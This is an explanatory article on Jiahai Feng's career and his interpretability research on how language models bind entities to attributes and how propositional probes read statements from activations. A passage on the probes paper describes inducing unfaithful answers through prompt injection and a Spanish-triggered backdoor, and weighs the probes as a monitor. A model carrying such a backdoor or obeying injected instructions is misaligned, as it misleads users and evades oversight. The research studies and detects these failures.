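# Jiahai Feng: career and research on the internals of language models

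## Education, doctoral work and present role

Jiahai Feng is a researcher in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained AI models arrive at their outputs. Feng is a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, according to the latest listings. Feng is the first author of three papers on the form in which large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, hold facts and how they get from those facts to answers.

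In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied how a model reading about several people tracks which detail belongs to whom. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt built on those findings in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024) to decode whole statements in a text, such as that Greg works as a nurse, from the numbers inside a model. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (2024), the same three authors studied why a model that has learned a fact in training can often answer questions about its consequences too.

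### From MIT to Berkeley

The main source for Feng's education is *Our People*, the staff page of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at Berkeley. Feng's entry is headed "PhD Student, Fall 2023 - Present", but the paragraph under it describes Feng as "a rising senior at MIT", meaning an undergraduate about to begin the final year. The paragraph therefore probably dates from the summer of 2022 or earlier, and CHAI seems to have put a new heading over an old text. The entry is evidence that Feng was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and began a doctorate in fall 2023. It doesn't give a degree subject or a graduation date, and both remain undocumented.

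The paragraph is out of date but still useful on Feng's early interests. It gives the aim as reverse engineering human intelligence to develop safe and robust AI. It also mentions earlier work on symbolic regression, on planning from natural language, and on the interpretability of transformers, the design that nearly all large language models share. Two of those topics match early papers listed under *Jiahai Feng* in dblp, a large computer-science bibliography, so the entry is unlikely to mix up two people of the same name.

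The oldest of these papers is *AI Feynman 2.0* (2020), by Silviu-Marian Udrescu, Andrew Tan, Feng and three others, including the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. It is about symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a table of data, and it appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

Feng collaborated on two further papers with Joshua Tenenbaum, who leads a computational cognitive science group at MIT. Katherine Collins, Catherine Wong, Feng and colleagues (2022) compared language models with people on reasoning problems unlike those in the models' training data, and looked for ways to make the models' behaviour more human-like. Lionel Wong and colleagues (2023) studied how a system can use language to learn the higher-level actions from which it builds its plans. Their paper first circulated as *Learning adaptive planning representations with natural language guidance*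 and then appeared at ICLR 2024, another of the main conferences, as *Learning Grounded Action Abstractions from Language*.

Feng's first published work on interpretability was the binding paper of October 2023, which lists UC Berkeley as the affiliation. It came out in Feng's first semester as a doctoral student, so some of the research probably started earlier. The co-author, Jacob Steinhardt, is an assistant professor of statistics and of electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley. According to MATS's *Jacob Steinhardt*, he is also founder and chief executive of Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for understanding AI systems. Russell joined the two as a co-author in 2024. All three of Feng's first-author papers appeared at major conferences: binding at ICLR 2024, propositional probes at ICLR 2025 and extractive structures at ICML 2025.

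Steinhardt and Russell may be Feng's advisers, but the formal arrangement is undocumented. Steinhardt co-wrote all three of Feng's first-author papers and Russell co-wrote two, and Feng belongs to Russell's centre, CHAI. CHAI names the advisers of many of its doctoral students, but not Feng's.

Feng's funding is better documented, since the papers acknowledge it. Feng and Steinhardt thank the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-making fund within the effective altruism movement, for supporting Feng. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* names the Transformative AI Fund as its replacement. By the time of the propositional probes paper, Feng held an OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship. Both papers also acknowledge the foundation Open Philanthropy's support of Steinhardt and of CHAI. None of the acknowledgements gives an amount.

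In 2025 Feng took part in the session "Cognitively Inspired Interpretability in Large Neural Networks" at CogSci, the annual conference of the Cognitive Science Society, with Anna Leshinskaya, Taylor Webb, Ellie Pavlick, Gustaw Opielka, Claire Stevenson and Idan Blank. The session combined the cognitive science of Feng's MIT years with the later work on model internals. Feng was also second author of *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in the main track of NeurIPS. It is the latest publication in ML Anthology's author listing, *Feng, Jiahai*.

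There is less evidence for 2026. CHAI's page still listed Feng as a current PhD student in September, but this is weak evidence because it also listed Hanlin Zhu as a current student. BAIR (2026), the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab, had announced on June 4 that Zhu was graduating and moving to OpenAI. Feng does not appear among the graduates in that announcement or, as of June, in *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026), a list of Berkeley theses on ODBMS.org.

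Feng's absence from BAIR's announcement and the ODBMS list is also limited evidence. BAIR's announcement omits at least one relevant graduate, Alexander Pan, whose 2026 thesis under Steinhardt is on the ODBMS list, and a thesis from later in the year would be on neither. Still, a doctorate that began in autumn 2023 would now be in its fourth year, and American doctorates in computer science commonly take five or six. Feng is most likely still a student at Berkeley. There is no record of a completed thesis, a new post or an employer.

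### Inside a language model

Following Feng's papers requires some familiarity with how a language model computes. The model processes text as *tokens*, chunks that are often a word or part of a word. "France" may be one token, while a rare surname may take three or four. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. For example, after "Alice lives in the capital city of France. Which city does Alice live in?", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability. Here Alice is an *entity*, a thing described in the text, and living in France is an *attribute* of that entity. For their main experiments, Feng and Steinhardt used only names and countries that are single tokens, so each entity and each attribute had one definite position in the text.

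The model passes text through a stack of *layers*, which all have the same design but have learned different things. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer then updates these vectors, which are called the model's *activations*. Each vector depends on its own token and the ones before it, because in models of this kind information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. For example, if a story mentions Alice's occupation before her name, the vector at "Alice" in the middle layers will differ somewhat depending on whether she is a nurse or a pilot.

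The model in the propositional probes paper has 40 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers, so the activations for a single token contain 204,800 numbers. Feng and Steinhardt write Z<sub>p</sub> for all the activations at token position p, arranged as a table with one row per layer. Most of the experiments in the binding paper consist of moving these tables or adding something to them.

A layer has two kinds of working parts. One kind, the *attention head*, carries information from one token to another. At each position, a head computes a score for every position up to and including that one, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and forms a weighted average of information from those positions. Suppose the text ends with a question about Alice, and at the last token a head puts a weight of 0.9 on the earlier token "France". The head then adds mostly information about France at the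 last token. A layer has many heads, which can do different jobs at the same time.

The other part is the *MLP layer* (multilayer perceptron, a simple and old type of neural network). It works on each token separately, without moving information between tokens. It transforms the vector at a token and adds the result back. If the vector already represents France, an MLP layer might add the information that the capital is Paris. This division of labour matters for the work on finetuned facts, where the authors look for the heads and MLP layers that take part in storing a fact and drawing a consequence from it.

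Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there, and do not replace it. This running vector is the *residual stream*. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer changes the vector x at a token in two steps:

u = x + (the sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x<sub>new</sub> = u + MLP(u)

Information that an early layer writes into the stream can therefore survive to a late layer, with other information added to it, and the final vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the heads and MLP layers have contributed. Many interpretability methods rely on this. They split a layer's contribution into simple pieces, each with a meaning that a person can name, and treat the pieces as building on one another from layer to layer.

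Patrawala and colleagues found that in five of seven major families of open models, adjacent layers systematically counteract each other, with one layer partly undoing what the previous layer added. The picture of steady accumulation is therefore incomplete. The effect occurs at nearly all tokens and is strongest on punctuation and numbers. They suggest that a layer may add several candidate features and the next layer may filter out the unsuitable ones. If that is right, it would help explain why small pushes along a feature often fail to change a model's behaviour. Layer outputs still add up in the residual stream, but the finding casts doubt on the inference that a model goes on to use whatever a layer wrote.

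Activations last only while the model is processing a text. The *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine what every head and MLP layer computes, are set by training and persist from one text to the next. *Pretraining* is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of general text and, in doing so, learns facts such as that people in Tokyo speak Japanese. *Finetuning* is shorter training on chosen data, starting from the pretrained weights. For example, a researcher can finetune a model on the sentence "John Doe lives in Tokyo", about an invented person, and then ask where John Doe lives without repeating the sentence.

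A model can get a fact from its input text or from its training. If the sentence about John Doe is in the input, reading it changes no weights, so the information has to be in the activations. If the sentence appeared only in finetuning, the information has to be in the weights, and the model must retrieve it when a question calls for it. Feng and Steinhardt use this contrast to distinguish their problem from an older line of research on factual recall, which studies what models learned in pretraining. Their own paper and the one on propositional probes deal with facts in the input, while the paper on extractive structures deals with facts learned in finetuning.

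Finding information in a model's activations does not show that the model uses it, because activations correlate with many properties of a text, some of which may play no part in the answer. Feng's papers therefore use *causal intervention*, in which the experimenter changes some activations, leaves the rest alone, and observes the effect on the model's answers. The binding paper calls this method causal mediation analysis and usually applies it in four steps.

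1. Run the model on a text that first places Alice in the capital of France and then Bob in that of Thailand, and keep the activations.
2. Run it on a second text of the same shape, with other people and with Japan where the first text has France.
3. Take the activations at "Japan" from the second run and put them in place of those at "France" in the first.
4. Ask the model where Alice lives, and where Bob lives, and compare the probabilities of the possible answers with those from the untouched run.

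If the model's output now places Alice in Tokyo and still places Bob in Bangkok, the activations at that one token encoded Alice's country, and the model relied on them.

The tokens after "France" draw on it through the attention heads, so a change at "France" would normally spread to the activations at "Bob" and "Thailand". Feng and Steinhardt prevent this by freezing the later activations of the text at their original values. Their experiment therefore tests what the activations at one token store. It does not show how the model built them, which would require tracing individual attention heads.

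The authors also use a shorthand that can mislead. They write that a model "believes" a given text when its answers fit that text, and that it is "confused" when its answers fit no consistent text. They explain in a footnote that this is only notation and that they do not claim language models have beliefs as people do.

Feng and Steinhardt describe two extreme results that a swap could have. The model might answer exactly as before, which would mean that the replaced activations had no causal role in the task. Or it might answer every question according to the second text, which would mean that the activations at a single token contained the entire context. They thought both results implausible. They expected each token to hold only limited, specific information, such as which country it is and some mark of whose country it is.

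## How a language model matches entities to their attributes

After reading that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, a model should answer "Bangkok" when asked for Bob's city. To do this, it has to keep track of which country goes with which person, because a list of the people and countries mentioned would be the same if Bob lived in Paris and Alice in Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt call this the *binding problem*, a term from psychology for the question of how people recognise that a feature belongs to one object and not another. Language models face this problem whenever a text describes two or more things of the same kind.

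A model could solve the problem in several ways. It could store "Alice" together with "France" at the token for France, or it could go by position and pick the country that comes soon after the name. Feng and Steinhardt argue for a less direct method, in which the model attaches an abstract tag, a *binding ID*, to the name and a matching tag to the country. The mechanism has four steps:

1. The model forms a binding ID for each pair, which doesn't depend on who or what is in the pair. Alice and France get ID 0, and Bob and Thailand get ID 1.
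2. The activations at "Alice" encode both Alice and ID 0, and those at "Bob" encode both Bob and ID 1.
3. The activations at "France" encode France and ID 0, and those at "Thailand" encode Thailand and ID 1.
4. When the question is about Bob, the model looks for the country with Bob's ID, finds Thailand, and answers with its capital.

Feng and Steinhardt add the condition that nothing in these activations affects the answer except the name or country and its binding ID. With this condition, two predictions follow from the mechanism about what happens when an experimenter moves the activations.

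### Moving the activations

One prediction, *factorizability*, is that the activations at a token hold everything the model will use about that person or country. Feng and Steinhardt tested it on LLaMA-30b, a Meta model with about 30 billion parameters, by replacing the activations at "France" with those at "Japan". Each country comes first in its text, so both should carry ID 0. As predicted, the model's answer changed only for Alice, whose city became Tokyo. When the researchers also replaced Alice's activations with those of a new person, say Carol, the model answered Tokyo for Carol and spread its probability roughly evenly over the possible answers for Alice.

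The other prediction, *position independence*, is that the model should use the binding IDs and ignore where in the text the activations sit. LLaMA models encode position by rotating vectors inside each attention head by an angle that depends on the token's position. Position is therefore not written into the residual stream, so an experimenter can make activations appear to come from somewhere else without altering them. Feng and Steinhardt moved the two names past each other step by step until they had swapped positions, then did the same with the two countries. If the model relied on position alone to work out who lives where, a full swap would have made it switch Paris and Bangkok. Moving the names changed almost nothing, and moving the countries changed the probabilities slightly.

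That slight change was a steady drift in which a country gained probability as it moved later in the text. Feng and Steinhardt interpret the drift as a bias rather than evidence against position independence. The later country gains probability whichever person the question is about, so the drift doesn't indicate who lives where. A plausible cause is that the rotation scheme weakens attention to distant tokens. Subtracting the median log probability that the first or second country receives across all texts and questions corrects for the bias without requiring the right answers. The accuracy figures in the paper include this correction.

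The argument for a bias is convincing, but the test is narrower than the name "position independence" suggests, because it moves the activations after the model has computed them. If the model had marked Alice as "first" and Bob as "second" while reading, those marks would move with the activations, and the answers would stay the same. A binding ID could therefore still be a record of order.

### Binding IDs as vectors

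If activations contain both a country and a binding ID, how do they combine the two? Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model simply adds two vectors. For an attribute a or an entity e in the k-th pair, the activations are

Γ<sub>A</sub>(a, k) = f<sub>A</sub>(a) + b<sub>A</sub>(k)

Γ<sub>E</sub>(e, k) = f<sub>E</sub>(e) + b<sub>E</sub>(k)

Here f is the vector for the content, such as France, and b is the vector for the binding ID. Entities and attributes have separate ID vectors, so Bob and Thailand share binding ID 1 but have different vectors for it.

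The experimenters can't observe b directly because it is always mixed with content, but they can estimate the difference between two IDs, Δ<sub>A</sub>(1) = b<sub>A</sub>(1) − b<sub>A</sub>(0). They took 500 samples with varying names and countries, subtracted the activations at the first country from those at the second in each sample, and averaged the results. Any country is as likely to come first as second, so the content vectors cancel in the average, leaving the difference between the IDs. The same procedure on the names gives Δ<sub>E</sub>(1).

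With this vector they could exchange the IDs of the two countries and leave the countries themselves alone, by adding it at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand":

f<sub>A</sub>(France) + b<sub>A</sub>(0) + Δ<sub>A</sub>(1) = f<sub>A</sub>(France) + b<sub>A</sub>(1)

f<sub>A</sub>(Thailand) + b<sub>A</sub>(1) − Δ<sub>A</sub>(1) = f<sub>A</sub>(Thailand) + b<sub>A</sub>(0)

France now has the ID that matches Bob's, so the model should answer Paris for Bob and Bangkok for Alice, even though the text has not changed. Swapping the names' IDs instead should have the same effect. Swapping both should restore the original answers, because Bob and Thailand would again have matching IDs. The table gives the share of answers that were correct according to the original text.

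| Change to the activations | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' IDs | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the names' IDs | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors of the same length, on countries | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors of the same length, on names | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors of the same length, on both | 0.97 | 1.00 |

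An accuracy near zero is stronger evidence than an accuracy near one half would be, because a model that had lost the information would still guess right about half the time. LLaMA-30b was wrong almost every time because it had swapped the two cities. The random vectors had no effect, so the result depends on the direction of the change, not just its size.

Feng and Steinhardt then used the smaller LLaMA-13b to test whether only a few special vectors work as binding IDs. They first gave both pairs the same ID, which reduced the model to guessing, and then added new vectors to each pair. They built these vectors by mixing two directions taken from texts about three people, the difference between the first and second IDs and the difference between the first and third. Many mixtures that never occur in normal reading, including some with negative coefficients, restored the right answers. The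 model answered reliably when the two pairs' vectors were far apart, but its accuracy fell to chance when they were nearly the same. Binding IDs thus seem to occupy a continuous *binding subspace*, which Feng and co-authors later used to decode whole statements from activations.

### Other tasks and direct binding

To test whether the model had learned a method that works only for sentences about capitals, Feng and Steinhardt took difference vectors from other tasks and used them on texts about three people and three countries. They first removed the original ID differences, which left accuracy near chance (0.33), and then put in those from the other tasks. Vectors from sentences of the form "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively" gave an accuracy of 0.87, almost the same as the 0.88 from the capitals task's own vectors. Vectors from a task about favourite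 foods gave 0.80, and those from a task about coloured shapes gave 0.71. Random vectors gave 0.31.

The weakest source, at 0.47, was a set of short biographies from which the model has to infer a person's occupation. The attributes in these biographies are usually a whole sentence long, so a method that changes a single token was unlikely to capture them.

The mechanism also worked when the question needed more reasoning. In one test on LLaMA-65b, the text placed Elizabeth in the capital of France, and the question added that the person living in Paris likes tan, then asked for Elizabeth's favourite colour. Accuracy was 0.73 and 0.79 for the two people, fell to between 0.24 and 0.28 when IDs were swapped on one side, and returned to 0.71 and 0.77 when they were swapped on both. In another test, each sentence joined three things, such as Carol, Italy and hunting, and the swaps worked nearly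 perfectly.

These texts are all artificial, and nearly all follow a fixed template, contain two or three pairs, and state each fact once. Feng and Steinhardt also found a task that a model solves differently, by what they call *direct binding*. The task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with the answer options listed before the review. One prompt might list "C: Negative" then "A: Positive", and another "A: Negative" then "C: Positive". LLaMA-30b couldn't do the task with the options first, so they used tulu-13b, a model further trained to follow instructions.

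The key experiment copied activations from one prompt to the other at two tokens, the final piece of the word "Negative" and the white space after it. The text at these tokens is the same in both prompts. If the model relied on binding IDs, copying the activations should have no effect, since in both prompts they would encode "Negative" and the ID of the first line. Instead, copying them almost completely reversed which letter the model gave for which sentiment, so the activations must have contained the letter itself. The model had stored the label and the option together and did not need a shared ID to link them.

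### Order and long lists

Later work supports the central finding that a model's activations contain separable binding information and that changing this information changes the model's answer. It has also revised the account of what a binding ID encodes and shown that, in longer texts, matching IDs is only one of several ways models find an answer.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui began the revision in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024). They gave Llama2-7B and several other models texts that place seven objects in seven boxes, and looked for the directions along which the activations for different boxes vary most. In the middle layers, one direction ordered the boxes by when the text mentioned them. Moving the first box's activations farther and farther along it made the model name the second object, then the third, and so on, with an occasional skip or repeat. In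 the example of Alice and Bob, the tags would mean "first" and "second".

This is the order of the entities, not their distance in tokens from the start of the text. When Dai and colleagues added filler words at the start, the position of every box changed, but its value along the direction hardly did. They also rewrote the texts so that an object and a box appeared near each other but were unrelated, as in a sentence that mentions an apple and then a box somewhere else. The order of the objects still matched that of the boxes along this direction almost as well as before. If the direction marked which object and box belong together, this match should have largely disappeared. Dai and colleagues conclude that the direction mainly encodes order, which the model then uses for binding.

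The conclusion is compatible with the 2023 experiments. Feng and Steinhardt numbered the binding IDs by order of mention and estimated them as differences between the second pair and the first, so their experiments could not distinguish a tag for order from any other kind of tag. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) also describes the ordering result as a sharper version of the binding ID account. The match is incomplete because Dai and colleagues analysed activations in the question, while Feng and Steinhardt changed activations in the text.

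In a follow-up by the same group, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied longer texts that state several facts about each entity. Suppose Alice was born in Spain and lives in France, and Bob was born in Kenya and lives in Thailand. A single number for Bob wouldn't be enough to distinguish Kenya from Thailand. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the activations at each attribute encode two numbers, one for the entity and one for the relation. These form a grid, with Thailand in the cell for the second person and the second relation. Disturbing the activations within this grid sharply reduced accuracy, while the same disturbance in random directions had little or no effect. The low-dimensional subspace described in 2023 therefore still applies, with an added dimension for the relation.

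A tag for order becomes less useful as a list grows. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of 20 groups, such as people and what they love. For groups at the beginning and end of the list, the answer depended almost entirely on order. In the middle, order accounted for only about 20% of the models' behaviour, and many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the right one. This fits the geometry found in 2023, in which nearby binding IDs were hard for the model to tell apart.

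Models make up for the blur with two other mechanisms. In the *lexical* mechanism, the model selects the country whose activations also contain the name Bob. This resembles direct binding, which Feng and Steinhardt had found in one unusual task. It now looks like a regular part of how models read long lists. The lexical mechanism can't answer the reverse question, who lives in the capital of Thailand, because "Bob" comes before "Thailand" and the activations at "Bob" can't contain anything about a later word. For that question, models use a *reflexive* mechanism, a pointer that leads directly to the token "Bob".

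Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that predicts the probability of each answer in a small model, Gemma 2 2B. The formula scored 0.95 on average, on a scale where 1 means that the predicted probabilities match the model's exactly. A version that used only exact order scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for assuming that all answers are equally likely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also point out that Feng and Steinhardt studied only two or three pairs and asked only for the last item in each. They are right about the number of pairs, and the limitation is important. Their point about the questions is true of the capitals task but not of all the others, since the shapes task has sentences like "The square is green" and asks for the shape, which comes first.

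An attention head scores each token it can attend to by comparing that token's *key* vector with the current token's *query* vector. In their 2023 paper, Feng and Steinhardt speculated that some heads use this comparison to match binding IDs. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), Lee, Belinkov and colleagues found good evidence for this in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. In heads that pick out the right box from nine, order takes up two or three dimensions of the comparison, and the object's identity takes up nine or ten. Changing either part of the keys moved some attention to another box, and changing both moved most of it.

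Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, applied the difference-vector method directly to queries and keys. In Gemma2-9B, shifting the binding ID in either the query or the keys moved attention to the wrong item. Shifting both nearly cancelled the effect, just as exchanging the IDs of both names and countries had in 2023. In two Llama models, most of the effect came from the keys and shifting both did not cancel it, so the matching differs between model families.

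Their texts also include a change, such as an instruction to swap the contents of two boxes. The models mostly kept the original IDs and redirected the search when the question came, instead of rewriting the whole arrangement at the time of the change. Binding IDs are thus more like addresses assigned during reading than an up-to-date picture of the situation.

### Model size and interpretability

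Feng and Steinhardt tested the Pythia and LLaMA families and found that only the larger models showed binding IDs, and that the interventions worked better as size increased. They suggest that larger models can therefore be easier to understand, contrary to what people often expect. Because two separately trained families used the same method, they also speculate that all sufficiently large models may converge on certain core representations, in which case findings about one model would carry over to others.

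The evidence since then is mixed. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on only a binding task. The networks developed binding IDs, and exchanging the IDs changed the answer in 100% of cases. The mechanism therefore does not require a large network, although a model that learns from general text may need to be large. Varied data mattered more. The share of cases in which the answer changed fell to 44% when every word served only as an entity or only as an attribute in training, and to 23% with a vocabulary of five words. A network without attention heads also reached 100%. This supports the idea of convergence, since networks with very different designs learned a similar solution, but only for a task much simpler than ordinary language.

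Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, give a reason to doubt that the methods of 2023 carry over fully to stronger models. They used sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", which push a model to attach two facts to the single word "food". Many large models did poorly, including Qwen3-235B, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded. The models that did poorly did much better when each fact had its own sentence, so grammar or vocabulary alone can't explain the failures. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that the successful models bind in more sophisticated ways. Those ways remain unknown because the models are closed, and the researchers could test only their answers, not their activations.

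## Reading a model's picture of a text from its activations

If a model tags each name and attribute with a binding ID, a researcher who can read the tags can work out who does what in a text without asking the model. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt developed a method for this in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. They hypothesize that a model may represent a text correctly and still give *unfaithful* answers, meaning answers that contradict the text, whether or not the text is true. For example, a malicious instruction in the input might change the model's replies without changing what its activations encode about the rest of the text. Someone reading the activations could then notice that the replies were unfaithful.

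### From tokens to statements

The method, a *propositional probe*, returns a list of simple statements. For "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." it should return WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). The experiments use 60 names and 71 attributes, which allow 4,260 different statements, so training a probe for each would be laborious. The method instead recognises names and attributes separately, then pairs them.

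Each category of word, such as names or occupations, has its own *domain probe*. To build the occupation probe, the researchers average the activations that represent each occupation, then subtract the mean of these averages from each one. This gives one vector u per occupation. For a new token with activation Z, the probe computes the dot product u · Z for every occupation. It returns the occupation with the highest product, or nothing if no product passes a threshold. At the token "nurse", the occupation probe should return nurse and the name probe should return nothing.

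The training texts come with a list of the facts in them, but the list doesn't show which tokens encode each fact. The researchers used gradients to estimate how much each token and layer contributes to the model's answer. Most of the information was at the word itself, in the middle layers, so they applied the domain probes at layer 20 of 40.

To pair the words, they needed the binding subspace. They could have used the difference vectors from the 2023 paper, but these may include differences that play no part in binding. They therefore searched for directions that change the model's answers:

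1. Take a text that says where two people live. Move the names' binding vectors to their midpoint, and do the same for the countries, so that the model can no longer tell who lives where.
2. Change the names' activations by a small vector x and the countries' activations by a small vector y.
3. Measure F(x, y), the probability of the right country, averaged over both people and 20 texts.

Changing only the names should not help, because the countries still have identical tags and there is nothing to match. Accuracy should rise only when x and y fit together. The researchers therefore compute how the effect of x depends on y:

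H<sub>ij</sub> = ∂²F / ∂x<sub>i</sub>∂y<sub>j</sub>, at x = y = 0

The method is named after the *Hessian*, a matrix of second derivatives. H is a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix, with one row and one column for each number in an activation vector. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition H = USV<sup>T</sup>, ranks directions by the strength of their effect. U contains the directions for names, V those for attributes, and S the strengths. The top 50 directions form the estimated binding subspace.

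The similarity between tokens s and t is

d(s, t) = Z<sub>s</sub><sup>T</sup> U S² U<sup>T</sup> Z<sub>t</sub>

with U and S cut down to those 50 directions and the activations taken from layer 15. The score is high when two tokens have similar values along the directions that matter most for binding. Using U for both tokens may look odd, since V contains the directions for attributes. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt suspect that a name and its attribute have the same binding vector around layer 15 and that the two vectors diverge later.

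The probe can now assemble its statements. The domain probes find Greg, Laura, nurse and physicist. If d(Greg, nurse) is higher than d(Laura, nurse), the probe pairs nurse with Greg, and it does the same for physicist. It doesn't have to decode the predicate, because an occupation can only go with WorksAs. (The example is purely illustrative, as neither nurse nor physicist is among the 14 occupations in the experiments.)

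In a separate test of the subspace, the researchers swapped two names' values along the 50 directions in texts about three people. The model then swapped those people's countries. This worked even when the third person was involved, although the Hessian came from texts about only two people. Random subspaces failed, and a subspace that a rival method, Distributed Alignment Search, learned by gradient descent failed for swaps between the second and third person. These results are good evidence that the model uses the subspace. The similarity score is less reliable than the swaps and did not clearly separate the second person from the third.

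### Stories and translations

The main experiments used Tulu-2-13b, a version of Meta's Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each text gives a country, an occupation and a favourite food for each of two people, so a perfect probe returns six statements. The training texts fill a fixed template with random choices from 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations. For the harder tests, GPT-3.5-turbo rewrote such texts as short stories and then translated the stories into Spanish.

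The researchers compared the probes with the model's own answers to direct questions such as "What is the occupation of John?", allowing only answers from the same word lists. One measure is the share of texts with all six statements right. The other, the Jaccard index, is the number of statements in both the decoded and the true list divided by the number in either. Five statements right and one wrong gives 5/7, about 0.71. The table includes two of the settings in which the researchers made the model answer wrongly.

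| Texts | Model's answers: all six right | Model's answers: Jaccard | Probes: all six right | Probes: Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Templates, prompt injection | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Stories, prompt injection | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, prompt injection | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
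| Spanish stories, backdoor | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

The probes carry over well from templates to stories when most of the statements must be right, but much less well when all of them must be. Most of the loss seems to come from errors in recognising words. In stories, the domain probes found exactly the right names in 99% of texts, countries in 92%, occupations in 88% and foods in 85%. If these errors were independent, all four would be right in about 68% of texts, so pairing errors account for the smaller part of the fall to 55%. In Spanish, the food probe was right in only 58% of texts.

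Pairing words with the right people still depends on a good subspace. When the researchers replaced theirs with a random one, the Jaccard index on templates fell to 0.33, which is what a method would score if it found every word but assigned half of them to the wrong person. The subspace from Distributed Alignment Search scored only slightly higher, at 0.35.

The researchers trained the probes' vectors only on simple templates but, according to an appendix, chose the thresholds using separate samples of the stories and translations. The harder texts were therefore not entirely new to the method, although the paper describes the probes as trained only on the templates.

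### When the answers go wrong

If the hypothesis is right, the probes should keep working when the model's answers become unfaithful. One test used *prompt injection*, in which someone places an instruction in the input to change the model's behaviour. The model's answers became much worse, but the probes performed almost exactly as before. Another test used a *backdoor*, a trained-in tendency that appears only on certain inputs, in this case Spanish ones. The model then got every statement wrong. The probes' Jaccard index fell from 0.78 to 0.68, so most of the information survived the extra training.

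The third test was about gender bias. The texts stated the genders and occupations of two people, and sometimes contradicted a stereotype. The researchers asked the model for the gender of the person in a given occupation, and separately used the probe to check whether the occupation had a higher binding similarity to "male" or to "female". Both methods did worse on texts that contradicted the stereotype, though the gap was much smaller for the probe. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt conclude that bias affects both how the model pairs words and how it answers afterwards. Their abstract is therefore too strong when it describes the decoded statements as faithful in all three settings.

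The gender result matters because the bias came from the model's ordinary training. In the other two tests, the researchers took a model that could read the texts and induced it to answer wrongly. A correct internal picture is less surprising in those tests than in a model that misreads a text without such interference.

The probes are also far too inaccurate to use as an alarm. The model answered all six questions correctly in 93% of ordinary stories, while the probes decoded all six statements correctly in 55%. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the two disagreed would therefore give a false alarm in at least 38% of these stories.

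### From decodable to believed

The paper describes the decoded statements as the model's beliefs about a text. The philosopher Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses what such a description would require. Many theories of mental content appeal to information, use or both. An internal state carries information about a fact if it varies with that fact, and the system uses the state if it appropriately affects later processing and behaviour. Probes mainly provide evidence of information, and interventions can add evidence of use. Chalmers calls Feng, Russell and Steinhardt's method "highly regimented and far from open-ended" but finds it suggestive because it builds statements out of parts.

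By this standard, the evidence is strongest for the pairing. The researchers derived the binding subspace from its effect on the model's answers, and the swaps confirmed that effect. There is weaker evidence that the model relies on the pairing while answering falsely. In the prompt injection and backdoor tests, the researchers read the activations but did not change them, so the tests don't show whether a different internal picture would have produced a different false answer.

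A later experiment on simpler texts comes closer to testing this. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave models eight random pairs of a noun and an action word, followed by random tokens and a question about one noun. They looked only at questions a model got wrong. Across 14 models, a probe found the right word in about 32% of these cases on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight words. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the model's answer and toward the probe's, accuracy rose in all eight models they tested this way, by 17 percentage points on average. Random pushes of the same size corrected far fewer errors.

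The models had therefore encoded some answers they failed to give, and the encoded information could change the output. Still, the probe missed the right word in most errors. When the experiment was repeated on four small models from other families, the push, applied at a fixed place, repaired at most 19% of errors.

Two of the same researchers then pointed out a gap in the argument. A probe that beats the model's replies doesn't prove that the activations contain anything the output lacks, because the output contains a score for every possible answer and the reply is only the answer with the highest score. In a simple example from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026), the right answer is either 0 or 1. The model's score for 0 is always 0, and its score for 1 is −2 when the right answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The model always replies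 0, but anyone who sees both scores can tell the right answer.

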